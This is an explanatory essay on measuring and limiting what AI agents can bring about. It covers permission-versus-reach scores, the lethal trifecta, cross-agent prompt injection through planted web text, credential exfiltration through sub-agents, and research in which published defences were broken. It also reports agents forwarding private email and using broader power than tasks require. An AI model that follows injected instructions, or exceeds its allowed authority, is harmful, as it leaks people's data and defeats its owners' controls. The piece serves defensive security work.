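A list of permissions shows what an agent may use, while the agent's reach is what it can bring about, directly or through other agents it can influence. Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) describes permission as the right to access an object directly, and authority as the possibility of triggering the object's behaviour without a direct link.

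Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, apply the idea to high-risk automated systems. A permitted request may still fail because another part of the system blocks it, and an event that nobody permitted may happen by another route. They look for the smallest groups of separately controlled parts that can cause an event, and they include powers to update, repair or override the system. In their own company's protocol, the ordinary route needs five such parts to cooperate, but replacing certificates reduces the number to three. An audit of the ordinary route alone would have missed this smaller group. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it does not test a running system.

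### How AuthorityLens measures reach

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into scores and applies them to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The paper calls every participant a principal, whether a person, an agent or a model that reviews requests.

They begin with a fixed list of outcomes, which they call a portfolio. Theirs has 599 outcomes in seven themes, from files and computer networks to business applications. Each outcome specifies a result but not the tool used to achieve it. Replacing a credential, for example, counts as complete only when the new credential works and the old one does not. They also fix the conditions in advance, including which accounts and connections already exist.

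For each outcome, they then find the smallest groups of participants able to produce it. A group counts only if removing any member would make the outcome impossible, so participants who aren't needed get no credit. In their example, a bank wants to compensate a client. If the agent handling the case has no access to payments, no group can do it. If the agent can pay directly, the smallest group is that agent alone, and if a second participant has to approve the payment, it is the two of them. The researchers repeat this for every state that a given configuration allows, because agents may start or stop other agents while they work.

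Three measures follow from these groups:

- **System Authority** is the share of the list that the whole system can produce: *v* = (number of possible outcomes) ÷ 599.
- **Authority Separation** is the average number of participants required. If *m(x)* is the size of the smallest group for outcome *x*, then *m̄* = (sum of *m(x)* over the possible outcomes) ÷ (number of possible outcomes).
- **Principal Authority** is a score for one participant. If *d(p, x)* is the size of the smallest group for outcome *x* that includes participant *p*, then *a(p)* = (sum of 1/*d(p, x)* over all outcomes) ÷ 599. An outcome that *p* cannot help to produce adds zero.

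A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant and 1/3 if it needs two. When Codex is set to ask the user for approval, its assistant can produce 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, and the other two are impossible. System Authority, the share of outcomes that are possible, is 597/599, or 0.997. Authority Separation, the average number of participants needed for a possible outcome, is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467. Averaged over all 599 outcomes, the assistant's score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764 and the user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233.

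### What the settings of three coding agents change

Chen and colleagues measured 13 configurations by inspecting source code and running controlled experiments. The table gives eight of them.

| Configuration | Outcomes one participant can produce alone | Outcomes needing two | Outcomes needing three | Impossible | Authority Separation | Main agent's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, asks the user | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
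| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

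Full Access raises the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raises the share that the assistant can produce without a person's approval from 53% to 100%. A team whose agent has to ask can therefore get almost all the same results as a team with Full Access, as long as someone spends the time to approve the agent's actions.

OpenCode has a Build mode for writing code and a Plan mode for planning, which restricts the main agent's usual way of editing files. Because the restriction leaves other routes open, both modes can produce the same 537 outcomes, each of which needs only one agent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the general route on which most outcomes depend, so the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. An owner who compared the two products by their mode names would expect similar limits and badly misjudge one of the products.

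Reviewers can also differ in power. In another Codex setting, a model called Guardian gives approvals in place of the user. The system's scores are identical to those in the table's first row, but Guardian's score is 0.457, about twice the user's 0.233. Guardian gets the same credit as the user for the 279 outcomes it reviews, and it can also produce 134 outcomes by itself. Most of these only read information, but 27 change something, even though Guardian's permissions are set to read-only.

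### Copying authority and splitting it

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects. The new agent may be able to do the same things as an existing agent independently, which Chen and colleagues call replication. Or the existing agent may need the new agent's agreement before it can act, which they call separation.

Copying an agent's permissions to another agent leaves the original agent's score unchanged. A Codex assistant can start further assistants with the same permissions, and they all score 0.764, including the original. In OpenCode, even a helper agent meant only for exploring code scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Splitting permissions between agents lowers the original agent's score. Without a reviewer, Gemini CLI's Yolo mode asks the user about only seven outcomes. Adding a reviewing model lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer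 scores 0.450.

The scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total, which matters if an owner wants to use them in a fair division. Suppose that agent A can produce an outcome alone, and B and C can produce it together. Chen and colleagues give A a score of 1 and B and C 1/2 each. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, would give them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1. B and C get less credit because A can produce the outcome without them. But A's existence doesn't affect what B's team can achieve with C's help, so 1/2 is the more useful score for that question.

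A team that runs ten copies of its agent may also finish much more work than a team that runs one, even though each agent has the same score. If the owner caps each agent's access but not the number of copies, that advantage remains.

### Equal lists and unequal power

Suppose the invented company builds a small portfolio of its own, letting East send email freely but requiring a person to approve each of West's emails. A person already has to approve every refund.

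| Outcome | East | West | Refunds | Research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A customer receives a reply | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A customer's private record leaves the company | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A customer receives a refund | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A product document changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average score** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0.125** | **0.25** |

East and West hold the same four permissions, with a total weight of 9, but West's score is half of East's. West and Research have very different permissions but the same score. A rule that gives similar teams identical lists of tools can therefore treat them unequally, and a team with a shorter list does not always have less power.

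Half of East's score comes from the power to leak a private record, which no customer wants it to have. A single score would count the loss of such dangerous power as a loss to the team, so an owner should keep two lists of outcomes. The list of results that claimants want is for judging a team's complaint that its agent can do too little, and the list of harmful results is for deciding what is safe.

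### What the scores leave out

The scores depend on which outcomes the researchers chose for the portfolio. Their list suits coding agents because it has 146 outcomes about files and content but only 62 about applications and business records, which would matter more to a support team. All 599 outcomes count equally, so reading the system clock adds as much to a score as deleting a directory tree outside the agent's workspace. Chen and colleagues describe equal weighting as a convention and allow for other weights, but choosing other weights brings back the problem with weighted totals. Even with equal weights, dividing one outcome into several narrower ones makes it count for more.

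The researchers may have missed a way to produce an outcome. If so, the true System Authority can only be higher than they report, and the number of participants required for an outcome can only be lower. An individual agent's score could be wrong in either direction. The study examined versions of the products from August 2026, and new versions may behave differently.

A reviewer counts as a full participant no matter how carelessly it reviews or who controls it. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so they did not test how often a reviewer would refuse. Wu and colleagues are stricter about control and treat two parts of a system as one if the same party can change both. By their standard, a reviewing model adds no independent check if whoever runs the agent can also rewrite the reviewer's instructions.

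The scores also measure whether an outcome is possible, not how often it happens. West's score for replying to a customer is 1/2 whether the approver answers in ten seconds or the next morning. East and West would have equal scores for looking up a customer's order even if East used the whole hourly allowance of record queries and West got none. The company needs its logs of completed cases and waiting times to find out whether West's customers receive replies.

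## Checking what several agents can do together

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination, and the combination may be spread across agents that never exchange messages. A company can therefore lose its customer records even if each agent's permissions are sensible on their own. After matching each agent's permissions to its task and comparing permissions across agents, the owner still has to look for these combinations.

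### Three permissions in one agent

East can read outsiders' tickets, access private records and send email, which together make up the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* why this combination is unsafe. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If a ticket contains instructions to look up another customer and send that customer's record to a stranger, East may well follow them.

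The theft needs all three permissions. Without the tickets, an attacker can't give East instructions. Without the records, East has no data worth stealing, and without email, it can't send the data out. Willison points out that a tool able to load an image from a web address can also pass data to whoever runs that address. If the company took away East's email but let it load images from anywhere, the theft would still be possible.

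Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. A new session starts with an empty context, so text from an earlier session can affect the model only if it was saved. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

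Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. Refunds reads tickets and customer records but has no email, so it falls outside the lethal trifecta. But it can pay out money, so it has all three of Meta's properties and needs the human approval the company already requires for refunds. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the broader property because his own warning covers only data theft.

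Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like East and gives three ways to make it safe. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or have a person check each draft to an untrusted recipient before sending it. Only the last option is realistic for East, because most of its customers are strangers and it needs their records to help them.

The company would not face this choice if it could filter out malicious instructions, but filters have a poor record. Willison's newsletter describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original publications had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, and human competitors defeated all of them.

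In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to one part of the rule. Meta's diagram labeled as safe the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things, but this combination can do harm even without access to private data. The Research agent reads the open web and edits product documents, so a hostile page could lead it to publish a dangerous instruction.

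### From a web page to East's records

Suppose the company accepts tickets only from business customers it has verified. East would then have private data and email but no untrustworthy input, so it would satisfy Meta's rule. Research also satisfies the rule, as long as the company does not count the product documents as a sensitive system.

The two agents are still unsafe together. An attacker puts an instruction on a web page, and Research copies it into a product document along with some useful facts. East opens the document to answer a ticket, finds the instruction in what looks like the company's own text, and emails a customer's record to the attacker. Neither agent has more than two of the three properties, but together they have all three. West is open to the same attack, but Refunds is not because it does not read the documents.

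Meta applies the rule to one agent at a time, so an owner who followed it exactly could still miss this route. Meta's example of an internal coding agent includes a partial remedy, which is to trace who wrote each piece of content and exclude anything by an untrusted author. That would protect East only if the record showed that the text came from the web. If the record listed Research as the author, the document would look internal.

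Phone security researchers encountered the same problem earlier. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two Android apps in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, one with access to Gmail credentials and the other with internet access. The first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out. They call this collusion, and distinguish it from the confused deputy attack, in which an app without a permission gets a more powerful app to act for it. AI agents can be drawn into either attack without intending to cooperate. In a 2025 case from Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, hidden text on a web page led a coding assistant to collect credentials and send them out through a browser sub-agent.

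### Separation of duty, and agents that approve one another

Separation of duty guards against dangerous combinations of permissions by requiring two or more distinct participants for a sensitive action. Businesses used it long before they had computers, and Clark and Wilson (1987) brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Their example is a purchase, which involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. If different employees do them, employees would have to conspire to commit the fraud, and Clark and Wilson accepted that the method fails when they do.

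*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents. L3M is Amazon software for running agents, built on two principles: whoever can produce an effect may not also authorise it, and a process that can read private data may not also send it. For example, an agent may edit the script that builds a program, but only a person can approve the script. The approval covers the exact text that the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

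Separation of duty is much weaker when agents approve one another. Suppose the company runs short of human approvals, so it lets East approve refunds and Refunds approve East's emails. Every sensitive action now involves two participants, and AuthorityLens would count both. But each agent relies on what the other has written about the case, so a requester can supply the reasons that get its own request approved. Both agents also read tickets, so a single hostile ticket can mislead the requester and the approver even if they aren't colluding.

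A different agent helps as a reviewer only if it can fail independently of the agent it reviews. In L3M, a model without tools reviews risky calls. Unless the owner configures a smaller model, the reviewer is the same model the agent uses, so both may well misread the same text in the same way. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra defence and rely on the permissions themselves to limit what the agent can do. They also warn that an agent's stated reason for a call may leave out where a value came from.

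### Measuring links between agents

An owner can find these routes among four agents by drawing a diagram, but needs a systematic method when there are hundreds. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes one that works from permission lists before the agents run. The method measures how far apart two resources are in the company, uses that distance to decide which links between agents matter, and then works out what each agent can reach along those links.

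A tree represents the company, with the whole organisation at the top, divisions and teams below it, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between two different resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>, so each level further down divides the distance by four.

The owner then multiplies the distance by a number between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are, using the higher number when they differ. An ordinary resource has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier is 1.75 for direct access to a resource where either secrecy or accuracy is critical, and 2 where both are. Because the multipliers differ by less than a factor of four, they can never make two resources in the same team look further apart than two in different divisions. These are the distances in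 Parisel's example company:

| Smallest unit containing both resources | Levels below the top | Distance in the tree | Distance × 1.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole company | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Operations | 1 | 1/8 | 0.21875 |
| Finance | 2 | 1/32 | 0.0547 |
| One team in Finance | 3 | 1/128 | 0.0137 |

Two agents can be linked if one writes something that the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. Parisel treats messaging links as two-way, because a reply can also carry a malicious instruction. A shared file shows only that two agents are in contact; the strength of their link is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read.

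In the example, one agent writes to a feed of financial rates and to a queue in Finance. A second agent reads that queue and the Engineering signing key that the company uses to certify its software. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, so the distance between the rate feed and the key is 1/8. Both have a multiplier of 1.75, and 1/8 × 1.75 = 0.21875. The owner chooses a threshold below which links do not count. Here it is also 0.21875, and the link counts because the formal definition includes links at the threshold. One passage in the paper uses "greater than" instead, which would remove three of the example's four links, so an owner should decide which rule applies before using the method.

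An agent's reach, which Parisel calls its effective autonomy, consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence by following the links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. **Limited span.** No two resources within an agent's reach are further apart than a set limit, which is 0.5 in the example.
2. **Approved links.** The owner has expressly allowed every link that counts.
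3. **No harmful pairs.** No agent that approves another's access can influence that agent or be influenced by it, and linked agents do not together reach two areas that the owner has ordered to be kept apart.

The third condition addresses the problem with mutual approval. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent requests a release and also writes the evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to approve it. Both agents stay within the span limit and the owner has allowed the link between them, but the pair fails this condition because the requester can influence its approver.

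### What the method finds in the invented company

Suppose the invented company has an Operations division that contains Customer Service and Product, and gives customer records a multiplier of 1.75. Research writes product documents, and East reads both those documents and customer records. The strength of the link is again 1/8 × 1.75 = 0.21875. This is enough to count under Parisel's threshold, so Research's reach includes the permissions of East and West, even though Research cannot access customer records. The company would have to explicitly allow both links or change the permissions.

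The result depends heavily on how the company draws its organisation chart, even when permissions stay the same. If Customer Service and Product reported directly to the top, with no Operations division, the link would have a strength of 0.875. East would exceed the span limit of 0.5 even without any links, because it reads both product documents and customer records.

The threshold can also make the calculation miss a route. Suppose the help desk starts copying each of East's emails to the customer's ticket, which Refunds reads. Everything involved belongs to Customer Service, so the new link from East to Refunds has a strength of only 1/32 × 1.75, or about 0.055, and falls below the threshold. A false claim could pass from a web page through Research and East to Refunds, but the calculation would stop at East. A company with few agents can avoid this by setting the threshold to zero and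 examining every link.

Parisel made up the example and chose the multipliers, so the paper illustrates the method but does not test it in the field. The example has no unapproved links and no areas that must be kept apart, so it does not show those two kinds of failure. The distance between two resources is the same whether an agent reads or deletes them. The model also has no label for text written by strangers, so Research's link to East would look the same if Research never used the web. An owner still needs to ask Willison's and Meta's questions about untrustworthy input. The method also overstates some risks because it assumes that an agent able to influence another can gain all of that agent's abilities. Parisel treats a positive result as a reason to review the configuration, not as proof that an attack would work.

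### Passing authority to another agent

Delegation deliberately links agents. A sub-agent should receive only the permissions its subtask needs, and any limits on the original request should be passed on with the subtask. In Surapani and colleagues' invoice case, the harm arose because a read-only restriction did not reach the finance sub-agent.

L3M's guarantee is less strict. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the software refuses any request for permissions that exceed the parent's. Eisenach and colleagues prove that this check holds at each delegation and that no agent can grant permissions to itself. The guarantee still allows a person to widen a sub-agent's permissions later.

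A sub-agent can stay within that limit and still receive far too many permissions. If East starts a sub-agent to translate a ticket, L3M would let East hand over its access to customer records and email, though translation requires neither. The owner therefore needs a second check, so that the sub-agent receives only those of the parent's permissions that the subtask requires.

Comparing an agent's permissions with its parent's does not help when East passes work to an existing agent that can do things East can't. If East asks Refunds to pay a customer, Refunds has a valid credential for the payment whether or not the request is legitimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that credentials may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it has authority to take there. It advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting. Refunds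 could, for example, accept a request from East only if it concerns an order belonging to the customer on East's current ticket.

### Software that follows information between agents

Permission lists show which routes exist, but finding out which text an agent has read and where it came from requires monitoring the running system. SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, does this using mandatory access control, in which the owner sets rules that users and agents cannot waive. The owner labels each agent, tool and database, and the software keeps a graph of the information passing between them. It compares each path with the rules, then blocks the action, asks the user or lets the action proceed. Because it follows paths across agents, it can stop a theft in which one agent reads malicious text and another sends the data.

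In the team's tests on standard sets of attacks, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier system that isolates tools from one another lowered the task success rate by up to 34%. The tests assume that the tools are trustworthy. Clever wording would be of little use to an attacker who had studied SEAgent, because SEAgent applies fixed rules. The attacker would look instead for a harmful path that the rules did not cover.

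Shared files are harder to track because agents may use them days apart. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) attach two labels to content in a shared workspace, one for how trustworthy it is and one for whether it is sensitive. A ledger keeps the labels when an agent saves a file, so the next agent to read the file inherits them. In the invented company, a document that Research wrote from a web page would keep its low trust label, and the company could stop East from emailing customer records after reading it.

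The team tested this on 12 attacks of five steps each and 12 legitimate workflows:

| Method | Attacks missed | Legitimate workflows refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checks each step against an ideal policy for the task | 4 of 12 | not given here |
| Uses a single yes-or-no label for contaminated content | not given here | 10 of 12 |
| Uses both labels and the ledger | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The step-by-step policy missed a third of the attacks because every step was within the task's limits. The legitimate workflows that the single label refused began with a reported problem, so such a coarse rule would most restrict agents that serve the public, such as East and West. Hegelich and colleagues wrote both the system and its test cases. With only 12 attacks, a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

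### Four repairs and what they cost East

Restricting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool is usually the least disruptive fix. For example, East could be allowed to email only the customer on the current ticket and query only the records for that ticket. If 4 of East's 90 cases an hour need a message to a courier, a person would have to handle those 4, and the rest would proceed as before. The restriction would not stop a corrupted product document from leading East to send that customer bad advice.

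To solve this, the company could cut the link from Research by giving East a copy of the documents that changes only after a person has reviewed Research's edits. East would sometimes answer from an outdated version, and each review would take some of the human attention that all the agents share. West does the same work and reads the same documents, so the company should change West's access too.

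Adding an approver for East's emails is much more burdensome. In the example, East resolves 95% of its cases when it can send email freely and 70% when it can't, so it would resolve 63 cases an hour instead of 85.5. At one email per case, East alone would need 90 approvals an hour, while the company can supply only 60 for all its agents. The approver should see the message, its recipient and the record the message draws on, since East's summary could repeat what the attacker told it.

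The company could instead split East's work between two agents. Eisenach and colleagues describe a version in which a sub-agent with no permissions reads the untrustworthy text and can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Even if the text completely misleads the sub-agent, its answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. That is enough to decide whether a ticket is urgent, but not enough for East to write a useful reply. If the sub-agent could also pass on a free-text summary, an attacker could put instructions in the summary.

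A second kind of split limits what can leave. One agent holds the private data and has no outside connection, and it sends short messages to another agent that does. Let *S* be the private data, *M* all the messages the first agent sends, *E* everything the second agent sends out, and *Z* the information that is already public. If the second agent learns about *S* only through *M*, and *M* always has a fixed length of *k* bytes, then

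*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

The left-hand side is how much private information gets out, and the middle term is the most the messages can contain. East could use this arrangement for its courier cases by passing a parcel number to an agent that writes to couriers. A limit of 200 bytes would allow at most 1,600 bits to escape, which protects the database as a whole but is enough for one customer's name and address. The limit also fails if the agents share a file or if the timing of messages carries information. L3M does not yet enforce it.

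These repairs burden different teams. Taking web access away from Research would protect East and West from planted web content without slowing either, but Research would lose its main source of information. Reviewing Research's edits would let all three agents keep their tools but make the support teams wait for updates. A security rule can establish that the present combination is unacceptable, which fair-division theory can treat as a conflict constraint. The company still has to decide which team gives something up.

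## Weighing task success against the risk of harm

An agent may need a permission for its work and still be able to do harm with it. East resolves many more cases when it can send email freely, but any of those emails could carry a customer's record to an attacker. Least privilege only removes permissions an agent can do without, so it doesn't settle whether the company should let East send email freely. The company has to compare the extra work done with the extra harm it should expect.

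### Discarding options that lose on both counts

An owner can start by listing the workable ways to set up an agent, then measuring how many legitimate tasks the agent completes and how much harm to expect under each. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The owner can discard every dominated option without deciding how much risk a completed task is worth. Plotted by task success and risk, the remaining options form a frontier along which more success always comes with more risk. Noyan's thresholds for granting permissions trace a similar curve.

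*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) supplies data for such a graph. Jing, an independent researcher, applied separation of duty to an agent that can run commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers only the exact contents of the file that will run and can be used only once.

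Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which leaves 117 that could. The results treat every request for human approval as granted, as if the agent could approve its own requests. The table shows the five versions that are easiest to compare.

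| Version | Normal tasks completed | Disguised attacks that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No controls | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 100% | 43.6% |
| Full system | 100% | 30.8% |
| Full system, with a check of the file just before it runs | 100% | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 88.9% | 7.7% |

The full system dominates the first two versions. The file check raised the share of approval attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, even though it seems to add nothing. A graph with two axes can hide a difference like this, so an owner should check what else varies before treating two options as equal. The owner still has to decide whether to add the sandbox, which stops three-quarters of the remaining disguised attacks but blocks 6 of the 54 normal tasks. With so few tasks, the true share of normal tasks blocked could plausibly be anywhere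 from 5% to 22%.

That loss may be avoidable. Jing found that the tasks were blocked because the gate and the sandbox let the agent write to different folders. If the company could safely make the two match, it would have a better option than any in the table. Jing also found a bug that made the system refuse every request of two kinds, which made it look stricter and therefore safer.

Instructions alone did much worse. Jing told three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to seek approval before any dangerous action, and tested each on 150 of the cases five times. The models let through 89.8% to 100% of the disguised attacks and blocked at most 3.3% of normal tasks. These samples differ from those in the table, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is very large.

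### A hard limit or a price on risk

A penalty on risk expresses harm in the same unit as benefit, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk, whereas a hard limit rules out certain options regardless of what they would achieve.

One argument for a hard limit is that the benefit and the harm may fall on different people. When East sends email freely, the company and most of its customers gain from quicker replies, but a customer whose record leaks bears much of the harm. Weighing the leak against task success implies that enough quick replies make up for it, and that customer has little reason to agree. Hard limits also suit losses that the company could not recover from, since a good average over many cases would not undo one such loss. However, hard limits can forbid valuable work when the risk is tiny.

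An owner can use both. In the "elastic least privilege" that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and leases more when it needs it, up to a maximum that its owner sets. The agent pays for each minute of extra authority from a budget that refills over time. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The cost per minute is

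*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h·w*,

where *w* is the weight of each extra permission and *h* increases when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination:

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of that combination already present in the session. Under Meta's Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The third would make the price infinite, and the system refuses it before calculating any price. The price therefore rises as the agent approaches the limit, but no budget can buy a way past it.

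Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack. A hidden instruction leads a coding agent to request access to one private repository after another, and the total cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The agent's budget covers eight repositories but not a ninth, so it limits the theft without preventing it. The hard limit stops the agent from publishing the code, and it still applies after the agent's access has expired, because the session has already handled private data.

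In a legitimate task, the simulated agent reads the code first, requests write access only once it knows what to fix, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units of its budget, compared with 240 for requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes. The researchers chose the figures to illustrate the idea, so the simulation doesn't show that real agents would economise this way. They also point out that the budget limits how much authority an agent holds rather than how much harm it can do, because a disclosure can take seconds. Where misuse can't be undone, they would set a hard limit or require approval for each use.

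Under the Rule of Two, East needs an exception for each message. If the limit instead prohibits any customer's record from reaching another person, East can keep working, provided the company can enforce this.

### What unapproved email is worth

To price the risk, the company must put a monetary value on both the benefit and the harm. Let *g* be the increase in the share of cases resolved, *v* the value of a resolved case (say €4), *p* the extra probability of email misuse per case, and *L* the loss from one misuse (say €10,000). Granting email access is worthwhile if *gv* is greater than *pL*, so the break-even probability is *p* = *gv*/*L*.

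| | East | West |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases handled an hour | 90 | 30 |
| Increase in share resolved | 25 points | 50 points |
| Extra cases resolved an hour | 22.5 | 15 |
| Value of those cases an hour | €90 | €60 |
| Break-even harm per case handled | €1 | €2 |
| Break-even probability of a €10,000 misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

East brings in more money, but West's grant remains worthwhile at up to twice the expected harm per case because email helps West more often. If the company will accept unapproved email from only one of them, the better choice depends on *h*, the expected harm per case in euros. East's net gain is 90 − 90*h* euros an hour and West's is 60 − 30*h*, so the two are equal when *h* is €0.50. East's grant is worth more below €0.50, and West's is worth more between €0.50 and €2. Above €2, the company should refuse both.

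This assumes that risk rises with the number of cases. If an attacker instead sends one malicious ticket a week to whichever agent can send email, the expected harm is the same for both agents, and East's grant is always worth more. The company therefore needs to know what the risk depends on, not just its size. It should also count only the risk that the grant adds, because the approvers would miss some bad messages too.

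### When the attacker adapts

For ordinary mistakes, the company could estimate the probability from experience. To be 95% confident that East's true rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need to see about 30,000 cases without a misuse. At 90 cases an hour, that takes about two weeks of continuous work. West's rate only has to be below 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 cases to show, but West works more slowly and would need three weeks.

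An attacker makes these estimates much less reliable. A fixed set of tests measures the average success of the attacks in it, while a real attacker looks for one that works and then repeats it. Jing chose the test cases before evaluating the system and didn't change them afterwards, which made the comparison between versions fair. But the results can't show what an attacker would do after studying the defences.

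Jing's check on the sandbox shows why it is necessary to know which attack works. The 7.7% in the table comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that provided a usable test, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates nearly match, but the five commands that the model had expected to take effect were not the five that did. One command that worked deleted a file on another drive, because the sandbox blocked writing there but not deleting. An attacker who discovered that gap could use it repeatedly, whatever the average rate.

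Granting a permission can itself change the probability of misuse. Nobody has much reason to plant instructions in East's tickets while it can't send anything out, but once it can, the effort may be worthwhile. Successful attacks also come in clusters. The company might see no misuse in 30,000 cases, then fifty instances in an hour after somebody finds wording that works. A good record against old attacks is therefore little evidence that an agent will withstand new ones. Researchers showed this by breaking 12 published defences.

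The break-even figure is still useful because the company can ask whether it has good reason to believe the true probability is far lower. If plausible estimates fall on both sides of the figure, more arithmetic won't show which side is right. Reducing the damage that one misuse can do will then help more than trying to refine *p*.

### Testing whether a control blocks legitimate work

A control can appear safe because it stops the agent from doing anything useful. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, test for this by pairing a forbidden use of some information with an authorised use that the task requires. Let *D* be 1 if the forbidden use happens and 0 if it does not, and let *A* be 1 if the authorised use is completed and 0 if it is not. The score for the pair is

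*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*.

The control succeeds only if it blocks the forbidden use and allows the authorised one. For East, the authorised use might be sending a customer their own order details, and the forbidden use might be sending them somebody else's. A filter that blocked every message containing customer data would score zero because it would block the authorised use too.

Averaging results separately for forbidden and authorised uses can hide this problem. Suppose a control blocks both uses in half of the pairs and allows both in the other half. It stops 50% of forbidden uses and permits 50% of authorised ones, but its joint score is zero because it never distinguishes between the two uses in a pair.

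Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in a control that filtered information only by its type. It withheld most of the forbidden values but got no pairs right. When the control also identified the specific record and its permission, and ordinary software removed forbidden values before the agent acted, it got about 99% of pairs right. In 2,304 trials of the final version, no forbidden value leaked word for word, but that measure would not catch values an agent had paraphrased or encoded.

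The researchers also tested combinations of pieces that look harmless on their own. For example, one agent supplies "12", another supplies "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Checking each piece separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the combined pieces allowed none. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 authorised actions, so in this test the owner could choose the safer check without blocking more authorised actions.

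The team then tried its controls on 24 tool-use scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's action in 21 scenarios without the controls and in none with them. The benchmark scored 21 tasks as successful with the controls, up from 9 without them.

The agent made exactly the required legitimate call in 5 of the 24 scenarios both with and without the controls, so that rise does not mean it became better at its work. In one example, both versions added the right lunch appointment to a calendar, but the unprotected agent also forwarded a private email, so the benchmark marked its task as failed. In an exploratory test with a Qwen model, the controls blocked the attacks but lowered task success.

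A less capable system can look safer. When Zhang and colleagues added an agent to relay messages, the team of agents proposed fewer forbidden actions but also completed fewer authorised ones, even though the messages' content did not change. An owner who counted only forbidden actions would have seen this as an improvement. The researchers built these scenarios to study particular failures, so the rates do not measure how often such failures occur in real companies.

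### Agents that use more power than a task requires

The risk of a permission also depends on how readily the agent uses it. Experiments suggest that owners can't rely on agents to always choose the narrowest tool that would work. If they could, granting a broader tool would add little risk except under attack.

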